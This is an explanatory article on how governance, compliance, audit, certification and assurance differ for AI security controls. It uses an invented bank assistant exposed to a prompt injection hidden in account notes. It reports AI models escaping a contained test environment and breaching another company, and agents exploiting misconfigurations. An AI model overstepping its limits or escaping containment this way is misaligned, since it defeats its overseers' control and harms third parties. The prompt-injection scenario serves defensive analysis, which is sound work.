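# How assurance differs from governance, compliance, audit and certification for AI security controls

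## What is an AI security control, and when does it work?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) protect it with security controls, such as filters on the text that enters a model and limits on what the model can do. They choose, check and vouch for those controls through five activities. Governance is deciding which risks are acceptable, who is responsible and which controls are required. Compliance is meeting obligations that come from law, contract, a standard or the organisation's own policy. An audit systematically examines evidence against stated criteria, for a stated scope and date or period, and reports a conclusion. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a named object meets a named standard. Assurance is justified confidence that a specific claim is true, and the work of producing the evidence and argument for it. People easily confuse these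 activities, and so mistake a compliance filing or a clean audit for proof that a control works today.

### Controls

An AI security control is a measure that prevents, limits, detects or corrects misuse of an AI system, attacks on it or unauthorised actions by it. The part about unauthorised actions is newer than the rest. The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, describes security controls as safeguards or countermeasures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. That description treats the system as the target, but an AI agent, meaning a system that can carry out actions towards a goal without step-by-step direction, can also cause security problems itself. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with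 the US security agencies NSA and CISA, therefore has a separate term, "control incident", for significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's policies or security measures. The same guidance advises developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

Four examples show how much controls differ. An input filter examines text before the model receives it and blocks what looks like an attack. A permission check controls the model's use of tools, which are other software it can call. When the model requests an action, ordinary program code compares the request with a rule and either carries it out or refuses. This is one way to apply least privilege, the security principle of giving no more access than a task needs. A monitor watches what the system does and alerts staff, so it limits harm only if it detects the problem and somebody responds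 in time. Because a monitor can miss problems, NIST, NSA and CISA list validating monitors as a separate practice from monitoring. The fourth control limits access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that hold the model's abilities, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the other three controls.

Whether an instruction to the model counts as a control is less clear. NIST, NSA and CISA include instructions about the scope of a task among their technical controls. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, reserves the term "deployment control" for mechanisms outside the model's own judgment. The narrower usage has a practical reason behind it, since a sentence in a prompt protects only as far as the model follows it. Official catalogues do not yet settle such questions. NIST is adapting its general list of controls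 to AI, but NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project had produced only a concept paper and one annotated outline by October 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term that US agencies must use for AI under an executive order of September 2026.)

### An invented bank

Take a bank, invented for illustration. Its customer-support assistant runs on a language model that an outside supplier hosts. The assistant reads the notes on a customer's account and can change contact details, including the phone number to which the bank sends security codes. Three controls protect it:

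- An input filter screens customers' messages and account notes for text that tries to give the model orders.
- A permission check allows a change only on the account of the customer who has logged in.
- A monitor alerts the fraud team to unusual patterns of changes.

Limits on access to the weights are the supplier's business, and the bank has to take them on trust or by contract.

The bank worries most about prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. An attacker might get a sentence into an account note telling the assistant to replace the phone number on another customer's account with the attacker's own. If the change goes through, the attacker receives that customer's security codes.

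It is now November, and the bank holds a February report on a red-team test, in which testers act as attackers to find ways a system or its controls fail. It also holds a compliance filing from April and an audit that covers the year to June.

### Why the model alone is the wrong thing to judge

The same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, because the harm an error can do depends on the model's tools and permissions. Without the tool that edits contact details, no injected sentence could change a phone number, however badly the model behaved. If the model had that tool and nothing checked permissions, a single error could hand over an account. Srivastava therefore argues for evaluating a "configured system", which is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, controls and operating context. He uses a made-up refund assistant to show how a high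 task-completion rate can hide a serious weakness in a control. The example doesn't prove the point, and Srivastava says that nobody has yet validated his method empirically, but the importance of permissions hardly depends on that method.

A configuration is the exact combination of model, prompts, tools, permissions, data and controls that is running. The bank can't see all of it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists what typically lies behind the name of a hosted model: the weights, one or more system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's text), a retrieval pipeline that fetches documents, misuse classifiers, text-generation settings, hardware and serving software. The bank adds its own prompts, notes, tools and rules. Suppose its developers give the assistant a second tool, which orders replacement cards, and forget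 to route it through the permission check. The model and its benchmark scores stay the same, but the bank is now running a different, less secure configuration.

### Four statements about one control

When an engineer at the bank tells a manager that the permission check works, she may mean any of four things.

1. **The check exists.** The code is in place, between the model and the tool.
2. **Its design is adequate.** If the check does what its specification requires, it will stop the changes that it should stop. A rule that covers phone numbers and omits email addresses fails here if the bank also sends codes by email.
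3. **It is operating.** The check runs on every request, as designed. It fails here if a software release opens a path around it, or if an overloaded server lets requests through unchecked.
4. **It achieves its purpose.** Attackers do not in fact take over accounts through the assistant, or do so no more often than the bank has decided to tolerate.

The fourth statement can be false even when the other three are true. If a thief logs in with a customer's stolen password, the check cannot distinguish the thief from the customer, so it will approve the change, as it was designed to do.

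NIST has a standard wording for much of this. The announcement of the 2021 draft of *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53A, completed in January 2022) describes the task as finding out how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". It also warns against treating assessments as checklists or as paperwork for passing audits. The wording is older than today's language models. NIST's glossary entry *security control assessment* traces one version to a 2016 White House circular on federal information. That version measures the outcome against the system's security requirements.

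"Implemented correctly" covers the first statement and adds that the builders followed the specification. "Operating as intended" matches the third, and "producing the desired outcome" the fourth. No phrase deals only with adequate design. An assessor can catch a poor design by its outcome, or by comparing it with the security requirements, but a bank that asks only whether its engineers built the check to specification will miss a fault in the specification. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats whether an AI tool that reviews software is the right tool for the job as a separate question from whether it is working, available and intact.

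Control effectiveness belongs with the fourth statement. It is how far a control produces its intended result under stated conditions, as distinct from merely existing. NIST's glossary entry *control effectiveness* puts the test in terms of risk: whether the control contributes to reducing it. Effectiveness is also the hardest of these properties to observe, for a reason that a formula from Srivastava makes plain. For harm that begins with a failure, and for a given configuration,

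expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given the failure) × average severity of the harm.

The bank's permission check acts on the middle term. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month and the log shows no wrongful change of a phone number. The check may have refused ten such changes, or the model may have requested none while the check was broken. Because the count of wrongful changes is zero in both cases, testers have to produce the failure on purpose to estimate the middle term, for example by sending a forbidden request straight to the check. Srivastava builds a graded ladder of evidence on this idea, which credits a safeguard only when someone has shown that it works under realistic failure.

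### Why AI controls are less stable than an access rule

A conventional access rule gives the same answer to the same request until somebody changes the rule or its surroundings. Lupo and colleagues note that an assessment of conventional software that scans code for faults also generally stays valid until the program, its rules, its scope or its environment changes. They find this assumption much less reliable for controls that contain a language model. The bank's permission check is a conventional control, but its input filter and monitor are not if they use a language model to recognise attacks.

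One cause is that outputs vary. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and usually draws one at random, so identical requests can get different replies. The probabilities also vary slightly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was sent the single letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities fluctuated around an average. The paper attributes such noise to the other requests that a server processes in the same batch and to differences between machines. One blocked attack is therefore weak evidence that a filter works. If a filter stops a particular attack 99 times in 100 and each attempt is independent, a tester who tries the attack once will most likely see it blocked, but an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once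 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Suppliers also change the system behind a model's name. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the model kept its name throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied. They split any claim about a hosted system into two parts, that some configuration had a given property and that the name still refers to that configuration. To test the second part, they collected 69,600 observations of a marker that OpenAI attaches to replies to identify the configuration behind them. Over two months, none of the six model names they tracked had a marker stable enough to rely on, even where OpenAI had pinned the version to a date. A new marker does not prove that the model behaves differently, so the result is better evidence about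 whether customers can identify the system than about how often its behaviour changes.

Chauvin and colleagues measured behaviour more directly. They queried 189 endpoints (addresses at which a supplier offers a model) from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, roughly one in seven. They detected no change on the other 160, so a customer should not assume that its model is always changing. The method does not distinguish a retrained model from new hardware, but either could affect a filter that operates close to its threshold.

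Customers can reduce this risk by choosing a model name that includes the full version number. Under Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy*, a model with a name such as "mistral-medium-3-5" receives no silent updates after general release, while the alias "mistral-medium-latest" switches automatically to each new version on general release. The bank would still need a way to check that Mistral keeps this promise about its own service.

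Attackers look for whatever the last test missed. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. His argument builds on Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of systems with finitely many rules. The proof doesn't show attackers how to find a successful prompt, and defenders could still make one very hard to find. But the bank can't test a filter once and consider it finished, so Vassilev recommends continual red-teaming and updating, along with preparation for quick recovery. The difficulty he describes comes from the ambiguity of human language. A permission check that compares two account numbers doesn't interpret language, so the bank has good reason to put its strictest limits there and expect less of the filter.

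The permission check still depends on the rest of the configuration. New tools, a new login system or a different model can each change which requests reach it and how much harm a wrong answer does. When that happens, the evidence from February is out of date.

### Five questions about the permission check

By November the bank's managers could ask five different questions about this one control. The last concerns "assurance", a term whose usage varies. *Mind the Gap*, an introduction to the subject from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, uses it broadly to include assessments, audits and certification. The table uses a narrower sense, close to that in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which distinguishes the strength of a control's functions from the measure of confidence in what the control provides.

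| Activity | Its question about the permission check | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Must the assistant have this check, given the risk that the bank accepts, and who is responsible for it? | A decision and a named owner |
| Compliance | Does the check meet the obligations that law, contracts, standards and the bank's own policy impose? | A finding for each obligation, sometimes a filing |
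| Audit | Does the evidence show that the check met the stated criteria during the year to June? | A reported conclusion for that scope and period |
| Certification | Does a third party formally state that a named object, which may or may not include the check, meets a named standard? | A certificate |
| Assurance | What justifies confidence that the check, in the configuration now running, stops changes to other customers' accounts? | A specific claim with its evidence and argument |

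## What do governance and compliance each settle?

Governance at the bank means deciding how many wrongful changes of phone number are tolerable, which controls the assistant must have, who answers for it and who may switch it off. Testing can't settle these questions, because the answers depend on what the bank wants and what it owes its customers. Once the bank has set a standard, tests can show whether the assistant meets it.

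### The decisions

Risk appetite is the amount of risk an organisation is willing to accept. Suppose the bank's board will tolerate one wrongful change of a phone number per million conversations. That limit is useful only if the bank can tell whether it is within it, and counting incidents is a slow way to find out. After *n* conversations without a wrongful change, the bank can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is within the limit, it would therefore need three million conversations without a wrongful change, which would take two and a half years at 100,000 a month. The assistant's configuration is very unlikely to stay the same for that long, so a board that sets such a limit also has to ask for other kinds of evidence.

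Someone also has to be responsible for the risk. An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its AI models, committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer and giving staff a way to report possible breaches to that officer anonymously. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of the company's board, to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

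The controls a developer requires often depend on how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in all four categories and to taking different measures at each tier. A simpler rule is enough for the bank, which can require every tool that changes an account or orders a card to go through the permission check.

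Finally, somebody needs the authority to stop the system. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. At the bank, the fraud team's duty manager might have the power to switch off the assistant's tools at any hour without asking the department that runs the assistant.

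NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, groups many of these decisions under Govern, one of its four functions alongside Map, Measure and Manage. Under Govern, an organisation matches its effort to its risk tolerance, documents roles, makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and sets policies for suppliers' software and data. NIST expects organisations to put these policies into practice effectively, but it places the regular assessment of whether controls work under Measure, and the means of deactivating a misbehaving system under Manage. The bank could complete most of the paperwork for Govern before anyone tested the permission check with a forbidden request.

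The bank's paperwork is useful because an auditor or a court can hold the bank to it if something goes wrong. The bank writes its rules into a policy and keeps a risk register, which lists each risk with its owner, its controls and their status. Before the assistant goes live, a named person signs an approval and so accepts the risk that remains. The register's status column deserves the most suspicion, since "implemented" there means only that somebody reported the control as implemented, and how reliable the entry is depends on what that person checked.

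### A sound policy with a missing control

Suppose the bank's developers add the card-ordering tool in August and leave it outside the permission check. A sentence hidden in an account note could then make the assistant order a card on another customer's account. The policy would still be sound, because it covers cards, names an owner and requires a sensible control. The register entry would still be true of the older tool, which changes contact details. A control that was set up correctly can also break later, for example when a software release opens a path around it. Nobody will find either fault by reading the policy, because neither changes its text.

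OpenAI published its framework, with loss of control among the four categories, in May 2026. Forlini reports that in July the company disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. A coalition of 15 states alleges, in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, that an experimental model ran without adequate safeguards or oversight and breached Hugging Face, another AI company. The framework's quality is open to argument, but even a careful reader in June could not have learned from it whether the test environment would contain the models.

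A board can narrow this gap by ordering a test after every software release. That would be good governance, but the order is only a policy until somebody runs the tests.

### Twelve frameworks, scored on paper

Sound policies matter even though controls can still fail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve developers published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, based their 65 weighted criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They sorted the criteria into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole effort.

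Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, for a total of 780 scores. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the matter, 50% means it covers the matter moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% means it is exemplary. A firm commitment ("we will") earned more than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

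Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision among the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 54%. On risk governance alone it would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%, so good provisions existed that most companies had not adopted. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit.

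Within risk treatment, the study's lowest scores were for "assurance processes". In the study, this term means measures against loss of control of a model, including evidence that the model is safe if other safeguards prove insufficient. It does not cover assurance in the general sense of justified confidence in a claim. OpenAI scored highest at 30%, the other eleven scored between 0% and 22%, and the median was 6%.

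No company scored above 10% on setting measurable thresholds for its safeguards against misuse. Such a threshold might require that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) succeed less than 1% of the time. Without a threshold, testers have nothing definite to compare their results with.

The percentages measure whether companies' documents contain certain commitments. Stelling and colleagues did not assess the quality of those commitments or test any safeguards. As they acknowledge, a company with strong practices and terse documents would score too low, and one that published detailed promises and broke them would score too high. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. The scores therefore cannot prove that a control is absent, even at 0%, or that it works, even at 100%.

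There are other reasons to treat the study with caution. Its benchmark is deliberately more demanding than current industry practice. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that the study assessed. Still, the study is good evidence about governance, because published commitments are one of the things governance produces. Many of those commitments were too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept them, which matters more now that breaking them can be illegal.

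### One obligation, from statute to filing

Compliance starts when a legislature, a customer, a standards body or an organisation's own board turns an expectation into an obligation. Safety frameworks were voluntary for most developers until January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish such a framework, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose much the same duty from 1 January 2027.

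Both laws apply to developers of frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws do not cover the bank, although they may cover its supplier.

Under SB 53, a framework must address the protection of model weights before release. The table illustrates this requirement with an invented developer.

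| Step | Example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | The framework must describe "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" | The law sets no level of security |
| Internal requirement | Two named people must approve every copy of the weights that leaves the training computers | The rule overlooks backups |
| Control | Storage software refuses an export without both approvals | An administrator's account can get around the software |
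| Record | The software logs each request, approval and refusal | Copies made through the administrator's account leave no entry |
| Filing | The published framework has a paragraph on two-person approval | The writer worked from the requirement and never looked at the control |

A fault at any step can reach the filing unnoticed. In this example, the log would show no violations, because the only copies missing from it are the ones that broke the rule.

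### What California and New York require

The New York column is based on the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as the legislature rewrote it in 2026.

| Duty of a large developer | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Describe the approach to ten subjects, review it yearly, and publish and justify material changes within 30 days | The same, but describe "in detail" how the developer handles the ten subjects |
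| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model | Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part | The same |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state agrees to |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred |
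| File a disclosure statement | No such duty | Every two years, and when ownership or other details change |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Security is a modest part of what a framework must cover. Besides protecting weights, the framework must address mitigations for catastrophic risk, incident response, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. "Catastrophic" means that a single incident contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The bank will probably find nothing in its supplier's framework about prompt injection through account notes, because neither act requires the supplier to write about harm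 below that threshold. New York's disclosure statement must list the developer's names, offices, owners and contact persons, but it doesn't have to include anything about controls.

Developers may also black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The exception is reasonable, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help attackers, but it may prevent outsiders from reading the passages that describe security controls.

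Neither law requires anyone to test whether developers' descriptions are true. Both include the use of third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations" among the ten subjects, but a developer only has to describe its approach. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis of the bill, notes that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and that the bill sets no standards for what they disclose. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) also finds no requirement for independent audits or red-teaming.

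California's legislators considered requiring developers to undergo yearly third-party audits of compliance with their own safety protocols. The requirement appeared in an earlier draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, and would have started in 2030 to give the young profession of AI auditing time to grow. The legislature dropped it to meet opponents' concerns and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois has since enacted its own audit requirement, and California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one of them sets up a registry and bars unregistered auditors starting in 2029.

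Incident reports can reveal some failed controls, but the laws define incidents too narrowly for these reports to fill the gap. Under both laws, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. A developer could lose its most valuable weights through a broken control and have nothing to report under these provisions. In an early test, California said that the breach at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

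### Duties of process, disclosure and result

Legal duties differ in what an organisation must do to satisfy them, and so in what compliance with them can prove.

- A duty of process requires an activity. Large developers must review their frameworks every year, for example, and SB 53 makes them give staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns.
- A duty of disclosure requires information to reach someone, such as the public or a state office.
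- A duty of result requires a state of affairs: no unauthorised person has copied the weights, or the permission check has refused every forbidden change.

Only a duty of result, which requires a company to achieve a specified outcome, directly requires that a control work. A company that must review its safeguards every year can meet that duty even if the review misses a fault. It can also meet a duty to publish a summary of its testing by accurately reporting that its safeguards failed.

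SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require developers to follow processes and disclose information. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closer to requiring a specific result. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers would have needed cybersecurity protections and the ability to fully shut down a model before they began training it. A regulator can check whether a shutdown works by asking for a demonstration.

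A duty of result can enter the newer laws in one way. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so a promise of an outcome in that framework becomes enforceable. Stelling and colleagues quote G42's standard that it should be "highly unlikely" for a malicious individual or organisation to obtain the weights of certain models. A company that falls short of such a commitment may have broken the law, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one, the rule exposes a company that commits to keeping jailbreaks below 1% to a legal risk that its competitor avoids by writing "as appropriate".

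Legislators have reasons to impose few duties of result. Nobody can build a filter that stops every possible attack, so an absolute duty would put every developer in breach, and a workable one needs a measurable threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the difficulty as an evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later, which is a fair defence of the law but also a reason not to treat compliance with it as proof of security.

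### The case for compliance

Voluntary commitments had already fallen short. Six companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks had not done so when Stelling and colleagues were writing. California's legislature found that reporting by the companies that did publish was not always consistent or sufficient. A law sets minimum requirements for every company within its scope, including those that would rather avoid the expense.

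It also makes someone answerable. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a large developer that withholds a document, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The law also bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report violations to the authorities. For the smallest company that counts as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue, so the fine alone may not deter much. A company may fear the lawsuit and the publicity more.

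Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, which gives the people who write a filing a reason to check it. They exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that honestly and reasonably believed in its two-person approval rule has not broken this prohibition, even if the administrator's account made the statement false. It may still be liable for failing to comply with its framework, because that provision has no good-faith exception, but someone would first have to discover the fault.

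Publishing a framework also lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group argued that OpenAI's published framework committed it to assigning risk tiers, but that the company had published none for its major releases since May, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident in its compliance and pointed to evaluations under a separate internal framework. The dispute is about whether OpenAI did what it had promised, so its outcome would not show how good OpenAI's safeguards are.

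Critics say SB 53 requires too little. Fortune (2026), reporting on an earlier allegation against OpenAI, quotes Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston on "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", because a company may write and revise its own safety plan as long as it follows the plan and does not lie about it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without third-party verification the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases. Ziosi views SB 53 more favourably, as a first step, but agrees that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The critics are right about verification, since the state cannot penalise a broken promise that nobody has noticed. This is a reason to add testing to the law, but disclosure is still useful because it gives testers a promise to test against.

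### The bank's April filing

Neither state's law applies to the bank, so we assume its April filing is a yearly statement to its own regulator. A named executive declares in the filing that the bank keeps an inventory of its AI systems, that it tested the assistant's controls in the past year, and that every tool able to change a customer's account goes through a permission check.

The board can learn from the signed statement that the bank had an inventory, that a test took place, and that an executive was prepared to sign knowing that a false statement could bring penalties. If the regulator requires all banks to file the same statement, the board also knows that its bank has met the common minimum.

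The declaration about testing shows only that a test took place, because the duty was to hold one. It would be just as true if February's testers had broken through every control, so the board has to read the test report to find out what happened. The board can't learn this from the regulator's silence since April either, unless somebody there examined the assistant, and receiving a form does not require that.

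Only the declaration about the permission check describes the control itself. It was true in April, when the assistant had a single tool, but has been false since August, when the developers added the card tool without the check. The bank has also been in breach of its own policy since then, but no document given to the board in November mentions this. Unless the regulator requires corrections between filings, the bank does not have to repeat the declaration until the following April, eight months after the fault appeared.

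## What does an audit establish?

The bank's April filing relies on one executive's signature. An audit gives such a statement stronger support because someone who did not build the assistant examines the evidence. The bank's audit supports claims only about the requirements that the bank and the auditor agreed on beforehand, and only for the year to 30 June.

### Scope, criteria and access

The auditor and the bank first agree on the scope, which sets the systems and dates the audit will cover. Suppose they include the tool that changes contact details, the permission check and the monitor. They leave out the supplier's model, which the bank cannot inspect, and the card-ordering tool, which did not exist until August.

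The meaning of a pass depends on the criteria. If the criterion is that the bank has a documented access policy for the assistant, the auditor can pass the bank after reading the policy. If the criterion is that the assistant changes contact details only on the account of the customer who has logged in, she has to find out what the assistant did. Either criterion could appear in the report under "access control", so a manager who reads only the conclusion can't tell which one the auditor used.

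The auditor then needs access to records, systems and staff, and the organisation under audit usually decides how much she gets. After OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and breached Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators had seven questions, all agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report. Investigators working under such terms may answer every agreed question correctly and still miss a more important problem that those questions don't cover.

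How much an auditor gains from more access depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the networks' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of a model's internals they could see. One task was to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real answer to a query or substituted its answer to a different one. Seeing the model's internal layers made the decisive difference in that task. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, extra queries and a larger network helped more. An auditor who suspects a company is showing her doctored results therefore has the strongest case for looking inside the model. The models in these two tasks were small classifiers, so a bank's auditor can't use the experiments to decide how much access to demand.

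### What a sample can miss

An auditor can seldom examine every case by hand, so she draws a sample. Suppose the permission check failed to run on 5% of the changes to contact details. Each randomly chosen change has a 95% chance of looking fine, and the chance that 25 of them all look fine is

0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28.

An auditor who tests 25 cases of a control that fails 5% of the time will find no failures more than a quarter of the time. After 25 clean cases, she can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 11%. She would need to test 59 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure in such a control.

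Controls also fail for a stretch of time and then recover. Suppose the check was down for 21 days in the year, and the auditor picks 25 days at random and looks at how it performed on each. The chance that she misses the outage altogether is

(344/365)²⁵ ≈ 0.23,

or about 22% if she never picks the same day twice. An attacker can take over a lot of accounts in three weeks. An outage of two days would escape her 87% of the time.

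These figures hold only if she samples at random from a complete list, and the list's completeness is often the weaker assumption. If she samples from the permission check's own log, requests that bypassed the check will be missing, however large the sample. A careful auditor instead starts with the record of contact details that did change and looks for an approval to match each change. Since both records are electronic, a program can compare all of the year's changes with the approvals, which removes the sampling error. The comparison still can't show how the check would have handled a request that nobody made.

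### Testing, findings and opinion

To learn whether a control works, the auditor has to test it herself. Auditors call this reperformance, and it generally gives stronger evidence than reading records or watching staff at work. Asking staff how a control works is the weakest method, because they may describe the design in good faith without knowing about a fault in the control.

Auditors often test an automated control only once for each kind of transaction, because unchanged code should give the same answer every time. They put the rest of their effort into checking how the organisation controls changes to the code. This approach suits a permission check but not an input filter that relies on a language model, because the filter's response to the same attack can vary.

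Each finding sets out the criterion, what the auditor observed and, usually, the cause and management's reply. She then judges whether the deviations are material, meaning serious enough to affect the decisions of someone relying on the report. If they are not, she gives an unqualified, or clean, opinion. A qualified opinion means the subject met the criteria except for a named problem, and an adverse opinion means it did not meet them. If the auditor could not get enough evidence, she disclaims an opinion. A clean opinion can therefore come with a list of deviations. The bank's managers should read that list, since a failure the auditor considered immaterial to the whole scope may still matter to them.

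Accountants use "assurance" for the degree of confidence that such a conclusion gives its readers, and they distinguish two degrees. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. It takes extensive testing and leads to a positive statement, such as that, in the auditor's opinion, the controls operated effectively in all material respects. Limited assurance takes less work, much of it questioning staff and analyzing figures. It leads to a negative statement, that nothing has come to the accountant's attention to suggest that the controls did not operate effectively. The value of that statement depends on how thoroughly the accountant looked, since someone who had barely looked could write the same sentence. The accountants' standards do not attach a percentage to either degree, so readers cannot convert "reasonable assurance" into a probability that the permission check works.

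### A date, a period and the months since

The bank can't audit its supplier's defences itself, so it will probably ask for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants devised the SOC 2 examination for companies that run services for others. An independent accountant judges the company's controls against published criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy.

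A Type 1 report contains the accountant's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on operating effectiveness, which means whether the controls worked as designed throughout a period, commonly three to twelve months. It also lists the accountant's tests and results. A supplier could receive a clean Type 1 report for a rule that its staff began to ignore the next day. With a Type 2 report, the bank at least knows that the accountant looked for such lapses, though sampling could miss some. Neither report has to include how often a determined attacker would succeed, because the accountant compares the controls with the criteria and the supplier's commitments to its customers.

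The period also ends before the customer reads the report. By November, more than four months have passed since 30 June. Suppliers cover this gap with a letter from their management, known as a bridge letter or gap letter, which typically states that management knows of no material change to the controls since the period ended. The accountant does not sign the letter or test anything for it. A bridge letter usually covers about three months, so it would not normally cover the whole gap to November.

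The same gap follows the bank's own audit. If its managers had written such a letter about the assistant in October, they would have sincerely reported no material change to the permission check. The check itself had not changed, but since August the assistant had been able to order cards without it.

### Mistaking a part for the whole

An auditor can be right about everything she tested and still mislead her readers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls this an abstraction error, in which someone tests one part of an organisation and treats the result as a conclusion about the whole. The paper describes four ways this happens at AI companies.

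- The auditor examines the flagship product, while staff use an internal tool with wider permissions.
- The company changes the configuration after the audit, or gives the auditor a test version that differs from the one customers use.
- Every component is sound on its own but the combination is unsafe. A model that refuses harmful requests in one chat may still contribute to harm inside an agent that chains many tool calls together.
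- The public interface is well defended, while thieves have an easier route to the model's weights behind it.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the most important unit and examine its computing hardware and governance as well as its models. That is sensible for judging how much danger a developer poses. The bank's managers have a narrower question, and they need a test of the permission check itself, because a company can receive a favourable conclusion overall even when one control is broken.

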